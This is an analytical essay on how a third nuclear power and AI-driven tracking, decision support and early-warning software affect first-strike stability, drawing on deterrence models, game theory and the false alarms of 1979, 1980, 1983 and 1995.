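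### Why a missile shield can have opposite effects

In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, Best and Bracken (1995) extended the index to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form. Among three countries, for instance, any one might fight any other, or any two might join against the third. They used the model to study missile defences in the United States and Russia, and found that small to medium-sized defences usually reduced stability when there were two powers but increased it when there were several.

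As a rough example, suppose two large powers each have a shield that can stop 100 warheads. An all-out first strike of 800 still gets 700 through. But if the victim has only 150 warheads left to fire back, the attacker's shield cuts the retaliation to 50. The shields help the country that strikes first much more than the one that waits, which makes a first strike more attractive.

A small power might have 120 warheads, of which 20 would survive an attack. Without a shield against it, it has a strong reason to fire first, because it can deliver 120 warheads that way and only 20 by waiting. Against a shield that stops 100 warheads, it can deliver 20 by firing first and none by waiting, so firing first gains it 20 warheads instead of 100. The large power has less to fear from attacking, because the small power's 20 surviving warheads would not get through. This matches the pattern Best and Bracken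 report, in which the American and Russian incentives to strike first rose and the other countries' fell by more.

The conclusion therefore depends on adding everyone's incentives together. That total can improve even if incentives worsen between the most dangerous pair of countries, and two countries are enough to start a war. The model also assumes that leaders know the forces on every side and compare expected damage. It leaves out false alarms, confused advisers and software that might misjudge the forces or the damage.

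The 1995 result is also based on the arsenals of the early 1990s, when the third-largest was tiny beside the American and Russian ones. The Arms Control Association reports a US intelligence assessment that China may have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. A shield that stops 100 warheads would block most of a 120-warhead attack but only a tenth of a 1,000-warhead one. The calming effect on the smaller power would then mostly disappear, while the large powers' shields would still be useful against weakened retaliation. Jerome Bracken's *Multipolar nuclear stability* (1998) returned to small and medium-sized defences because the effect of additional armed countries was still poorly understood. Using the 1995 result to argue for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, would be a mistake without rerunning the model with current forces.

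AI tracking and missile defence also make each other more effective. In the example in the table, a country with 500 weapons could deliver 100 after an attack, or 40 if tracking cut the share that survive to 10 per cent. A missile defence that stopped 30 warheads would reduce the 100 to 70, but the 40 to 10. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes the related point that an attacker with a working defence may not need to destroy every missile. How far AI can lower the share of weapons that survive is therefore central to the argument.

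### Finding mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a large lorry that carries a missile, hides in a garage, tunnel or forest, and moves before an enemy can aim at it. China and Russia have them for their long-range nuclear missiles, and the United States does not. To destroy one, an attacker must notice it, recognise it, follow it, and hit it before it moves again. AI has made much more progress with noticing and recognising launchers than with following and hitting them.

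Image recognition was already good by 2020. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) reports accuracies above 95 per cent for aircraft, cars and ships in a standard set of satellite images. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) reports that people using software to search for Chinese-style air-defence sites reviewed about 2,100 candidate locations in 42 minutes, 81 times faster than searching by eye. Those sites are fixed, unlike the mobile launchers in a nuclear force.

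Even an accurate program would have trouble picking launchers out of a whole country's traffic. Suppose 100 launchers are on the road among a million other lorries, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each correctly. It would find 95 of the launchers and wrongly flag about 50,000 lorries. An analyst could discard most of these by checking their location and surroundings, but the launchers would keep moving in the meantime.

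Satellites also have to pass over often enough to keep track of mobile launchers. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a commercial fleet of 21 satellites that can photograph a given place six times a day on average, with plans for up to 30 times a day. Thirty evenly spaced visits would be 48 minutes apart. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel up to 32 kilometres and park under a roof. Ordinary cameras are also of little use at night or through cloud.

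Radar works in darkness and through cloud, so Thomas MacDonald simulated fleets of radar satellites in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MacDonald (2021), in *Hide and Seek*, found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. That estimate may now be too high. Fetter and Sankaran note that launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket, and that satellites have become far cheaper to build. But lower costs don't address MacDonald's main reason for doubting the threat, which was that cheap countermeasures, such as realistic decoys, would defeat the radar. Countries already have some of these countermeasures.

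Decoys can help a force survive a first strike. Suppose an attacker with 90 weapons can find and destroy 90 of 100 launchers, leaving ten. If the defender adds 100 convincing decoys, the same attack would destroy only about 45 real launchers, leaving 55. The attacker would need twice as many weapons to reduce the survivors to ten again. AI may help attackers spot decoys, and it may also help defenders design them. Fetter and Sankaran expect the new technologies to make countries better at deceiving an enemy as well as at finding its forces.

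In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Paul Bracken of Yale (not the Bracken of the 1995 model) agrees that no single technology would be enough, but he thinks studies of one sensor at a time overlook what many sources could reveal together. He expects the breakthrough to come from using AI to combine sources such as satellite pictures, drone video, tracked phones, hacked computers and human informers, and to direct further searches. A soldier's phone, a security camera or a late fuel delivery might give away a launcher that was hidden from a radar satellite.

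By September 2026, Bracken was writing as though this had largely happened. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he argues that AI, combined with other technologies, now makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets that nobody could reliably follow until recently, including submarines and many missiles. He illustrates this with a car insurer's phone app, which records a customer's speed, routes and left turns, and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. He calls the app "highly suggestive" of what the American and Chinese militaries are doing.

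The comparison with car insurance apps understates how hard it is to track mobile launchers. Insurance customers install the app themselves to get a discount, while a launcher crew can leave its phones at the base, change its habits and drive decoys around. An insurer can also lose track of a few cars without much harm, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* stresses that a disarming strike requires an attacker to find and follow all of a country's mobile launchers and process the information in time to use it. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt were independent, an average of five would survive. The chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 per cent (0.95^100). At 99 per cent per launcher, it would be only about 37 per cent.

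Bracken's argument is stronger as a warning about what governments will believe. Much of the relevant work is secret, and during the Cold War the United States worked hard to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, with some success. In 2020 he suggested that a forecast doubling of China's arsenal might reflect Beijing's awareness of AI-directed searching. That is a guess about motive, but it fits what China has built since. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon counts 350 new Chinese silo launchers, about 100 of them already loaded with missiles. Tracking software doesn't help an attacker target silos, because their locations are already known. But an attacker using two warheads per silo would need 700 for the new silos alone.

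Countries can also respond to better tracking by spreading mobile missile launchers out from their bases, so that more of them survive a first strike. Bracken notes that no country has ever dispersed all its mobile missiles. Doing so in a crisis would be risky, because an enemy could mistake the move for preparation to attack and might strike before the launchers disappeared.

### Finding submarines

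Missile submarines matter more than launchers for the three-way balance, because a country with enough of them need not worry about how many warheads its rivals own. The best recent evidence suggests that these submarines are still safe. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most often mentioned as threats to them and found that only one, AI analysis of passive sonar data, could improve detection. He judged it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines would appear in the coming decades.

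Passive sonar listens for a submarine without sending out a signal. AI can be trained to pick out the submarine's faint noise from the sounds of waves, shrimp, whales and ships. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a talk on the same research, Sanchez said he ruled out quantum sensors and more advanced acoustic sensors because they do not solve the problems that currently limit detection. He ruled out lasers and satellites because they would need improvements far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

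Even a large gain in listening range may not be enough to find submarines across an ocean. A sensor that hears a submarine 10 kilometres away covers about 314 square kilometres, so a navy would need some 32,000 sensors to cover 10 million square kilometres. If AI doubled the range, each sensor would cover four times the area, but the navy would still need about 8,000. American missile submarines can use an even larger area, tens of millions of square kilometres. The size of the ocean does not protect every country's fleet equally, because a noisier submarine that has to leave port through a narrow strait is easier to find.

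Underwater sensors also have to transmit what they detect. Radio waves do not travel far through seawater, which makes it hard to link underwater drones into the kind of network that armies use on land. Jones and Victor (2026), in Brookings' *AI below the waterline*, conclude that physics, for now, keeps the seas "far from transparent". O'Connor (2026), in Newsweek's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, quotes Jones on the limits to how far, how fast and how much people can communicate with a distant underwater drone, and reports that the US Navy's large Orca drone has been delayed by about five years.

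The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar against submarines during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise, according to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026). The trial shows that the navy considers the approach worth funding, but it falls far short of tracking every missile submarine a country has at sea for weeks without losing one.

Unlike Sanchez, David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, argues in the UK Defence Journal that AI and sensor networks are making the ocean transparent and that submarines will no longer move unseen. He notes that some analysts expect submarines to adapt by going deeper and slower, and he is unsure whether a transparent ocean would bring more stability or less. Sanchez's argument is stronger on present evidence because he tested each technology against the physical limits on detection. However, his conclusion rests on unclassified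 research, and his forecast extends decades ahead.

The pace of research is the main reason to be careful about that forecast. OpenAI has published a thought experiment in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress at the old pace, before the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and faster research would not change how sound and radio behave in water. It could also help make submarines quieter. But a navy that buys submarines to last for decades is counting on them to stay hard to find for all of that time.

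Submarine crews have other ways to respond. *The US submarine force should be silent no more* (Clark, 2023) proposed that the US Navy generate noise and hide its submarines in the confusion. A country can also attack the sensors that track its submarines. *China's military wants to target US undersea sensor network* (Peck, 2025) reports that Chinese experts believe the American undersea surveillance system has several weaknesses. Such an attack might protect Chinese submarines in a conventional war, but US leaders could see it as the first step towards a nuclear one.

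### Tracking one rival and threatening another

With three nuclear powers, a system that one builds to track a rival's launchers may also threaten the other rival. Bracken wrote in 2020 that the United States was looking for mobile missiles mainly in countries such as North Korea and Iran, while China mostly wanted to track ships and aircraft. But satellites in low orbit pass over many countries, so American radar satellites bought to watch North Korea or China could also watch Russia, and Chinese satellites looking for American aircraft carriers could photograph Russian launchers. Fetter and Sankaran warn that systems built for routine military purposes could make other countries worry about the survival of their nuclear forces.

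Some parts of a system for tracking one country's nuclear forces are easier to reuse against another's. Satellites, data centres and communication links are useful against any country. Software trained on Chinese launchers would need new examples before it could reliably recognise Russian ones, and knowledge of Chinese roads and garages would not help in Siberia. Much less carries over under the sea, where a line of microphones near a Chinese submarine base cannot detect a Russian submarine in the Arctic.

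In the earlier example, better American tracking raises a single rival's requirement from 500 weapons to 1,250, an increase of 750. If the tracking works equally well against Russia and China, and each of them also wants enough weapons for two rivals, each country's requirement rises from 1,000 to 2,500. The combined increase is 3,000 weapons, four times the increase in the two-power case. This is the worst case, because it assumes that both countries build more missiles instead of hiding the ones they have, and that each insists on separate weapons for each rival.

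Better tracking of mobile launchers would make China and Russia less secure but would barely affect the security of the United States, since its land-based missiles are in silos and most of its survivable weapons are at sea. Russia and China might respond even if the tracking did not work. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, the Indian nuclear analyst Manpreet Sethi lists inflated perceptions of strategic advantage among the dangers of military AI, alongside real threats to second-strike forces. Satellite images can reveal new silos but not what a rival's software has been trained to recognise. If the United States told Russia that its tracking system was only for North Korean launchers, Russia could not easily check.

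## Does a third power make a crisis between the other two more dangerous?

In a crisis, governments judge each other's intentions as well as weapons. In 1964, the year China first tested a nuclear weapon, two articles disagreed about whether more great powers would make those judgements more dangerous. Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued that a world with two great powers was safer because each knows who its rival is and has only one opponent to assess. Decades later, Waltz (2000) still held this view, writing that uncertainty about strength multiplies as the number of states grows and that it is hard to estimate how well a coalition will hold together.

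Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, thought extra powers would restrain conflict because each one draws some of a government's limited attention away from any single quarrel. A government that divides its attention equally gives all of it to a lone rival, half to each of two rivals and a tenth to each of ten. A dispute that gets a tenth of a government's attention is less likely to grow into a war.

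This argument applies only weakly to three powers. Adding a third power cuts the attention each rival receives only by half, while raising the number of pairs that could quarrel from one to three. A government in a nuclear crisis would also set other business aside, however many rivals it had.

Waltz took a different view of uncertainty when nuclear weapons were involved. He argued that Soviet leaders were more cautious during the Cold War because they did not know whether a move in Europe would provoke Britain or France to retaliate. Uncertainty about who will join a war can therefore deter an attacker who fears extra enemies, as well as tempt one who hopes for allies.

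### Who gains from a war between the other two?

In his Hudson Institute essay on parity, Andrew Krepinevich expects a third power to make striking first more tempting. He starts from a more reassuring picture, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's comparison of the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. With three scorpions, an attacker would also weaken itself in front of the third, which seems to give it another reason to hold back.

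Krepinevich argues that a leader who believes an attack is coming sees a choice between striking first and being struck, not between war and peace. A third power adds to the pressure to strike first, because a country weakened by an attack would then face a second enemy. If American leaders suspected an imminent Chinese strike, they might fear that waiting would leave them exposed to Russia too. The argument assumes that the leader already expects an attack, that striking first would save much of the country's force, and that the third power is hostile enough to exploit the damage.

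Caitlin Talmadge, in a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, which Narang and Sagan edited in 2022, gives more weight to the way a third power restrains the other two. In her example, three countries have 25 nuclear weapons each. Two of them fight, leaving the "winner" with ten weapons and the loser with two. The country that stayed out still has 25, more than double the other two combined. Leaders who foresee this should avoid starting the war. Talmadge also doubts that any two of the three powers would keep up an alliance for nuclear war, since each would do better by letting the other two fight. Her argument assumes that leaders think beyond the war and that the bystander can stay out.

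Both arguments fit into the simplified model of first-strike stability, where a leader strikes first if the estimated chance of an enemy attack exceeds F/S. Let T₁ be the further harm a third power could do to a country that had struck first, and T₂ the harm it could do to a country that had waited and taken the first blow. The threshold becomes

(F + T₁) ÷ (S + T₂)

Suppose F is 20 and S is 100, so the threshold without a third power is 20 per cent. If the third power would exploit an attacker and a victim equally, with T₁ and T₂ both at 30, the threshold rises to 38 per cent and Talmadge is right. If a country that struck first would stay strong enough to protect itself, with T₁ at 2 and T₂ at 40, the threshold falls to 16 per cent and Krepinevich is right. Secure second-strike forces support Talmadge's argument, because retaliation would leave the attacker almost as weak as its victim.

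There is some evidence that planners think this way. Talmadge cites American documents from 1972 about an option to strike China during a war with the Soviet Union, partly to stop China from "emerging as the dominant nuclear power" afterwards. Soviet arms-control negotiators likewise implied that they would need a reserve to account for Chinese forces. But the American example is hardly reassuring, because a country that expects to be bombed in a war between its rivals has a reason to fire before that happens.

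In *Tripolar Instability*, Litwak (2023) focuses more on how a war might start. He argues that nuclear stalemate pushed the superpowers' Cold War competition into regions where neither had vital interests. He sees higher stakes in today's disputes over Taiwan and Ukraine, which China and Russia consider vital. He also thinks deterrence has become more delicate, because the collapse of arms-control agreements and new ways of attacking satellites and computers could revive the temptation to strike first.

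Both premises would make a rivalry between just two countries more dangerous, so they are little help in judging the effect of a third. Litwak adds that whatever one of the three does affects the other two, and his example partly shows restraint. During the war in Ukraine, China supported Russia diplomatically and expanded trade with it, but withheld arms sales and warned President Putin against nuclear escalation.

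A bystander can also change its mind. Astorino-Courtois (2021), in *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, the NSI study for STRATCOM, uses Taiwan to set out four kinds of crisis:

- The United States and China confront each other, and Russia has no part in it.
- Russia stays out but watches for an opening, so the United States has to deter China from attacking and Russia from joining in.
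- The United States faces China over Taiwan and Russia over Ukraine in two separate crises, and must also keep its rivals from coordinating.
- All three take part in a single conflict, perhaps with Russia giving China intelligence or blocking American ships.

A government that assumes the third power will join every crisis may provoke it into joining. If Russia meant to stay out of a crisis between the United States and China, but the United States raised its nuclear readiness against both China and Russia, Russian leaders would have a new reason to get involved.

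### A three-way duel

Game theorists have used a three-way duel, or "truel", to study the advantage of standing aside. Ann, Ben and Cara take turns firing, in that order, until only one is alive. Ann hits her target a third of the time, Ben two-thirds of the time, and Cara every time. Anyone may miss on purpose.

Ann's best first move is to miss. Ben then fires at Cara, because she would otherwise kill him on her turn. Two times in three he hits her, and Ann gets the first shot in a duel with Ben, which she wins with probability 3/7. One time in three Ben misses, Cara kills him, and Ann has a single shot at Cara with a one-third chance of hitting. Ann's overall chance of survival is

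(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or about 40 per cent.

If Ann fires at Cara instead, a hit is bad news for her. It gives Ben the first shot in their duel, and her chance of survival drops to 1/7. A miss leaves her where she would have been if she had missed on purpose. Her chance is then

(1/3 × 1/7) + (2/3 × 25/63) = 59/189, or about 31 per cent.

When Ann holds her fire, she survives about 40 per cent of the time, Ben 38 per cent and Cara 22 per cent. Ann is the worst shot and Cara never misses, so the chance of surviving falls as accuracy rises.

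Astorino-Courtois applies the duel to the three nuclear powers and finds that its lesson depends on the level of conflict. In conventional war, Russia and China are both weaker than the United States and have reason to combine against it. Below the level of armed conflict, the United States may be the weakest of the three, and its rivals might do best to compete with each other. At the nuclear level, each is strong enough to deter the others. A crisis that moved from one level to another could therefore change which powers had reason to side with each other.

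But the rules of the duel make a fight inevitable, because each player wants to be the only survivor. If all three merely wanted to live, they could all keep missing on purpose. The duel also leaves out retaliation, the most important feature of a nuclear rivalry. Suppose that anyone who is hit gets one last shot at the attacker. Ben would die whenever he hit Cara, because she never misses. Cara would survive hitting Ben only one time in three. Neither has a good reason to fire first, so Ann can no longer count on them to fight each other.

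Ann is also safe while the others shoot, but a nuclear war could damage harvests far beyond the countries that fought it. All three duellists know exactly how well the others shoot, whereas governments have to estimate their rivals' strength and resolve, and may get both wrong.

### One defender and two challengers

Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, built a game in which the third party can do more than wait. It has one Defender, who prefers things as they are, and two challengers, who want change. For example, the United States might be the Defender over Taiwan, with China as Challenger 1 and Russia as Challenger 2. The numbers show who moves first and not who is stronger. The game goes as follows:

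1. Challenger 1 either accepts the status quo, which ends the game, or makes a demand.
2. The Defender complies or defies.
3. If the Defender defies, Challenger 1 backs down or presses on. Pressing on starts a conflict, and Challenger 2 then decides whether to join it with a demand of its own.
4. If the Defender complies, Challenger 1 has won. Challenger 2 may then make its own demand, and the Defender must either give in again or fight Challenger 2 alone.

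Each player's preferences determine its type. Two types of Defender are staunch, meaning they would rather fight, even against both challengers, than give in to the first demand. Two are submissive and would rather give in. The two types in each pair differ only in whether they would fight Challenger 2 after yielding to Challenger 1.

When the Defender defies Challenger 1, a Hesitant Challenger 1 backs down, a Determined one presses on, and a Cautious one presses on only if it expects Challenger 2 to join. Challenger 2 can be willing to fight the Defender alone, willing only to join a fight that has already begun, or unwilling to do either. Four types of Defender, three of Challenger 1 and three of Challenger 2 make 36 combinations.

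If all the players know each other's types, the outcome can be found by starting with the last move and working backwards. A submissive Defender facing a Determined challenger knows that defiance means war, so it will comply. The challenger knows this too, and makes the demand. Against a Hesitant challenger, even a submissive Defender will defy, because it knows the challenger will back down, so the challenger never makes a demand. The results for all 36 cases are:

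| Defender | Challenger 1 is Hesitant | Challenger 1 is Cautious | Challenger 1 is Determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either staunch type | Deterrence holds in all 6 | Deterrence holds in all 6 | Deterrence holds in all 6 |
| Either submissive type | Deterrence holds in all 6 | Deterrence fails in 4 of 6 | Deterrence fails in all 6 |

Deterrence therefore fails in 10 of the 36 cases, or 28 per cent. In Zagare's version with a single challenger, which has only two types on each side, deterrence fails in one of four cases, or 25 per cent. On these figures, a second challenger seems to make almost no difference.

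A fairer comparison removes Challenger 2 from the same 36 cases. A Cautious challenger then has no one to wait for and backs down, so deterrence fails in only six cases. Challenger 2 is responsible for the other four failures, the only cases in which Zagare finds that Challenger 2's type makes a significant difference. He concludes that a defender should concentrate on deterring whichever rival would move first.

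In five of the ten failures, the Defender gives in to both challengers. In three, it gives in to the first and the second holds back. In the other two, it gives in to the first and fights the second. With complete information, the game's only wars are with the second challenger, the opportunist, so there would be none without it.

None of these counts are probabilities, because nothing makes the 36 combinations equally likely. If the players' types are independent, the chance that deterrence fails is

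chance the Defender is submissive × (chance Challenger 1 is Determined + chance it is Cautious × chance Challenger 2 would join)

Giving every type equal weight produces 10/36 again, but the third power can be nearly irrelevant or a major danger depending on how likely each type is. Suppose the Defender has a 10 per cent chance of being submissive, Challenger 1 has a 20 per cent chance of being Determined and a 30 per cent chance of being Cautious, and there is a 50 per cent chance that Challenger 2 would join. Deterrence then fails 3.5 per cent of the time, and the second challenger accounts for 1.5 percentage points of that. If those chances are instead 60, 50, 40 and 90 per cent, in the same order, deterrence fails about 52 per cent of the time, and the second challenger accounts for about 22 percentage points.

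The finding also depends on the assumption that staunch Defenders would rather fight two challengers than give in to one, which Zagare says needs more study. A real country might be willing to fight either China or Russia but prefer making concessions to fighting both at once. For such a Defender, deterrence would fail in four of the nine possible combinations of challengers, in each case because Challenger 2 was ready to join.

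The game leaves out the restraint that Talmadge describes. Challenger 2 can stand aside or turn on the Defender, but it cannot take advantage of a weakened Challenger 1, so adding Challenger 2 can only make things worse for the Defender. The game therefore measures how much harm an opportunist could do but cannot show whether a third power does more harm than good.

### What changes when nobody is sure

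When the players are unsure of each other's types, Challenger 1 has to guess whether the Defender would fight. Suppose Challenger 1 values winning at 10, the status quo at 6 and backing down at 0, and, if it is Determined, values war at 2. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the Defender is staunch and would defy a demand, a Determined challenger can expect (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 2), or 6.8, from making the demand, which is better than the 6 it gets from the status quo. If the chance is 60 per cent, it can expect only 5.2, so it does better not to make the demand.

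The dividing line for a Determined challenger is 50 per cent. For a Hesitant one, which would back down and get nothing if the Defender defied it, the line is 40 per cent. These invented values reproduce the main patterns that Zagare describes:

- Above 50 per cent, neither type makes a demand.
- Between 40 and 50 per cent, a Determined challenger makes a demand and a Hesitant one does not.
- Below 40 per cent, even a Hesitant challenger may try its luck. If the challenger is probably Hesitant, it will sometimes bluff. If it is probably Determined, both types make demands and deterrence fails.

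War with Challenger 1 is possible here only because not everyone is fully informed. A Determined challenger may make a demand hoping the Defender will give in, then discover that the Defender is staunch.

Zagare also finds that deterrence can hold even when the Defender is probably submissive, if the Challenger thinks a submissive Defender might resist anyway. The same countries with the same weapons could therefore end up at peace or in a confrontation, depending on what each expected of the other.

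Challenger 2 has the most influence when the Defender's credibility is in the middle range, because a Cautious challenger might then either make the demand or hold back. Suppose the Defender has a 45 per cent chance of being staunch, and a Cautious challenger values war at 2 with help and at −4 alone. If the challenger thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Challenger 2 would join, making the demand is worth 5.86 to it, slightly less than the status quo. At 90 per cent, the demand is worth 6.13, so this small change in the challenger's estimate leads it to make the demand and causes a crisis with the Defender.

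Zagare expects this danger zone to appear just before or just after a rising challenger catches up with the defender. The period as China nears parity would then be risky. But he assumes that balanced capabilities indicate middling credibility, and a country with fewer weapons may still care more about the dispute.

### Do regional powers rule out a stable arrangement?

Air University's *Asymmetric Core* makes the more sweeping claim that regional nuclear powers "empty the core" of stable coalitions among the three major ones, and so make simultaneous global stability mathematically impossible. In cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can make binding agreements, the core is the set of all ways to divide the benefits of cooperation that leave no group able to do better by breaking away. If the core is empty, every possible arrangement gives some group a reason to leave.

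Suppose the United States, Russia and China can produce benefits worth 100 by cooperating, while any two could produce 60 without the third. An equal split gives each about 33, so every pair gets about 67 and has no reason to leave. If any two could produce the full 100, every pair would demand 100 and no split could satisfy all three pairs, so the core would be empty even without a regional power.

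In the first case, adding a regional power that contributes nothing to any group leaves the equal split among the three major powers stable. But if the regional power can raise the benefits of any two major powers from 60 to 80, while all four together still produce only 100, the others would have to give it at least 40 to keep it from leaving with a pair. They could give it no more than 10 if they also wanted to keep each pair from leaving by itself. No division meets both conditions, so the core is empty.

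A regional power can therefore destabilise a coalition, but it does not by itself make stability impossible. The result depends on the payoffs, and Air University published its claim as a one-paragraph abstract that gives none. An empty core means only that partnerships will keep shifting. Three countries that do not trust their partners could still deter one another if each had a second-strike force.

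India and Pakistan are a more concrete example of how regional powers matter. According to Talmadge, the United States cites China's build-up as a reason to modernise its own forces, China responds to the United States, India to China, and Pakistan to India. Indian improvements can then give China another reason to build. This may lead to more weapons in all four countries without giving any of them a reason to strike first.

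### Where machine analysis enters

The players in all these models act on beliefs about how likely a rival is to fight, whether the bystander would join, and whether two rivals are working together. AI decision support could supply or alter any of these beliefs. Astorino-Courtois notes that a third major power creates uncertainty about whom a threat is aimed at and who is aligned with whom, which planners could ignore when there were only two powers.

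Governments have misjudged a third power's intentions without AI. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, Soviet officials sounded out the United States about a nuclear attack on Chinese forces. The Americans discouraged the idea. Talmadge recounts that Chinese leaders learned of the Soviet approach but not the American response, and concluded that Washington supported Moscow and was waiting to join the war late, on the winning side. Three times they convinced themselves that an attack was imminent. They evacuated cities and put their nuclear missiles on alert.

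That same autumn, President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to press the Soviet Union into helping end the Vietnam War. Soviet leaders noticed the alert but did not seem to connect it with Vietnam. Talmadge thinks they may have taken it as a warning to leave China alone, since their ambassador complained at the time that Washington was using China against them. Soviet records are still closed, so this is uncertain. China had gone on alert because of the Soviet threat, but when Nixon's advisers heard of the Chinese alert, they wondered whether China was reacting to the United States or to a Soviet response to the United States.

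The misunderstanding may have helped to calm the Soviet-Chinese crisis, but a similar one could make another crisis worse. Suppose American software reports that Russian and Chinese forces raised their readiness in the same week. Suppose also that this would happen 90 per cent of the time if the two governments were coordinating and 30 per cent of the time if they were not, because both often react to the same American exercises. An analyst who had put the chance of coordination at 10 per cent should then raise it to 25 per cent. If the software's designers overlooked the shared cause and assumed that forces acting independently would raise their readiness in the same week only 3 per cent of the time, the software would start from the same 10 per cent and calculate a 77 per cent chance of coordination.

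More accurate analysis would not always make a crisis safer. The Cautious challenger made no demand when it saw an 80 per cent chance of help. If software could predict with certainty what Challenger 2 would do, the Cautious challenger would learn in four crises out of five that help was coming. Making the demand would then be worth 6.4 to it, so it would make one in those crises instead of always holding back. But a Determined challenger that knew it was facing a staunch Defender would avoid a war it might otherwise have blundered into.

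AI may also weaken the restraint that Deutsch and Singer expected from divided attention, because software can monitor two rivals as closely as one. If its estimates were good, AI could ease Waltz's concern about complexity. Two researchers from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told Astorino-Courtois that methods from computer science, including AI, might help solve strategic games too complicated for the usual approach. But even a program that solves the game perfectly will give bad advice if someone enters the wrong figure for Russia's willingness to join China.

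AI could misjudge a rival's resolve even with only two powers, but a government can mistakenly believe that two rivals are colluding only if there is a third power. This mistake counts as a joint effect of AI and the third power only if governments that use AI make it more often, or act on it more readily, than China's leaders did without AI in 1969.

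## Does machine analysis make a false alarm more or less dangerous?

Governments usually form beliefs about a rival over weeks or months, but a false alarm can change those beliefs in minutes. In the four best-known cases, two American and two Soviet or Russian, people found a reason to doubt the warning before anyone fired.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

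On 3 June 1980, screens at American command posts again showed incoming missiles, but the number kept changing and differed from post to post. A faulty computer chip was putting 2s into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers found that the sensors had detected no missiles. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Its sensors had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not yet trust the system.

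On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Scientists had launched it to study the aurora. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice never got to the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and ended when the track showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

Better pattern recognition might have helped in 1983, if engineers had trained the software on sunlit clouds, and perhaps in 1995. It would have helped little in 1979, when the false data was designed to look like an attack, or in 1980, when the fault lay between the sensors and the screens. In both American cases, officers learned that the alarm was false by bypassing the central computer and contacting the sensor stations directly. A system that merged every source into one picture would make that check harder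 unless the stations could still report separately.

### Fewer alarms, each more believable

Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting in any given hour of a severe crisis. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. Over a million such hours, there would be on average 10 attacks, 9.9 of them detected, and 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 9.9 ÷ 109.9, or about 9 per cent.

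If AI cuts the false alarms tenfold, to 10 in a million hours, the chance that an alarm is real rises to 9.9 ÷ 19.9, or about 50 per cent. That makes each false alarm much easier to believe, even though there are far fewer of them.

Whether this is safer depends on how sure a leader needs to be before acting. One leader in the simplified model of first-strike stability would strike first if the chance of an enemy attack were above 20 per cent. The model is about striking before the enemy does, but launching on warning involves a similar comparison. The table shows what this leader would do if the alarm were the only evidence.

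| False alarms per million crisis hours | Chance that an alarm is real | Mistaken attacks per million crisis hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0 |
| 39 | 20% | 39 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 | 91% | 1 |

With the worst system, the leader ignores every alarm, so no false alarm causes a war. Once the chance that an alarm is real passes 20 per cent, the leader acts on every alarm, and the number of mistaken attacks jumps from none to 39. Further improvements reduce that number. A leader who would act on a 5 per cent chance benefits from every improvement, while one who needs 95 per cent never acts on an alarm alone in any of these cases. Secure second-strike forces on all sides raise the chance a leader requires before acting, so better warning software is safest where the weapons are hard to destroy.

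Confirmation can matter more than the first alarm. Suppose a separate radar confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. The radar would confirm only one of the original 100 false alarms, and a confirmed alarm would be real 91 per cent of the time. An ordinary second sensor would therefore make an alarm as believable as cutting false alarms a hundredfold would. As before, this works only if the two sensors' mistakes are independent.

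The result also depends on how likely leaders thought an attack was before the alarm. If they put the chance of one starting in any given hour at 1 in 1,000, they could be 91 per cent confident that an alarm from the original system was real, even without AI.

A second rival may double the number of mistaken attacks or make no difference, depending on what causes the false alarms. If each rival's exercises and rocket tests caused separate false alarms, a country using the better software would launch 20 mistaken attacks per million hours when watching two rivals, compared with 10 when watching one. The original software would cause none in either case, so the additional 10 would be a joint effect of AI and a third power. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in American computers, and faults like those would occur however many rivals the United States had.

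### The case for more time

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe the optimists' view that AI would make warning safer because software can process far more data in a short time than a person under stress, and so could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer missed attacks would also help stability, because a leader who trusts the system to detect a real strike has less reason to take every faint signal seriously and can wait for a clear one.

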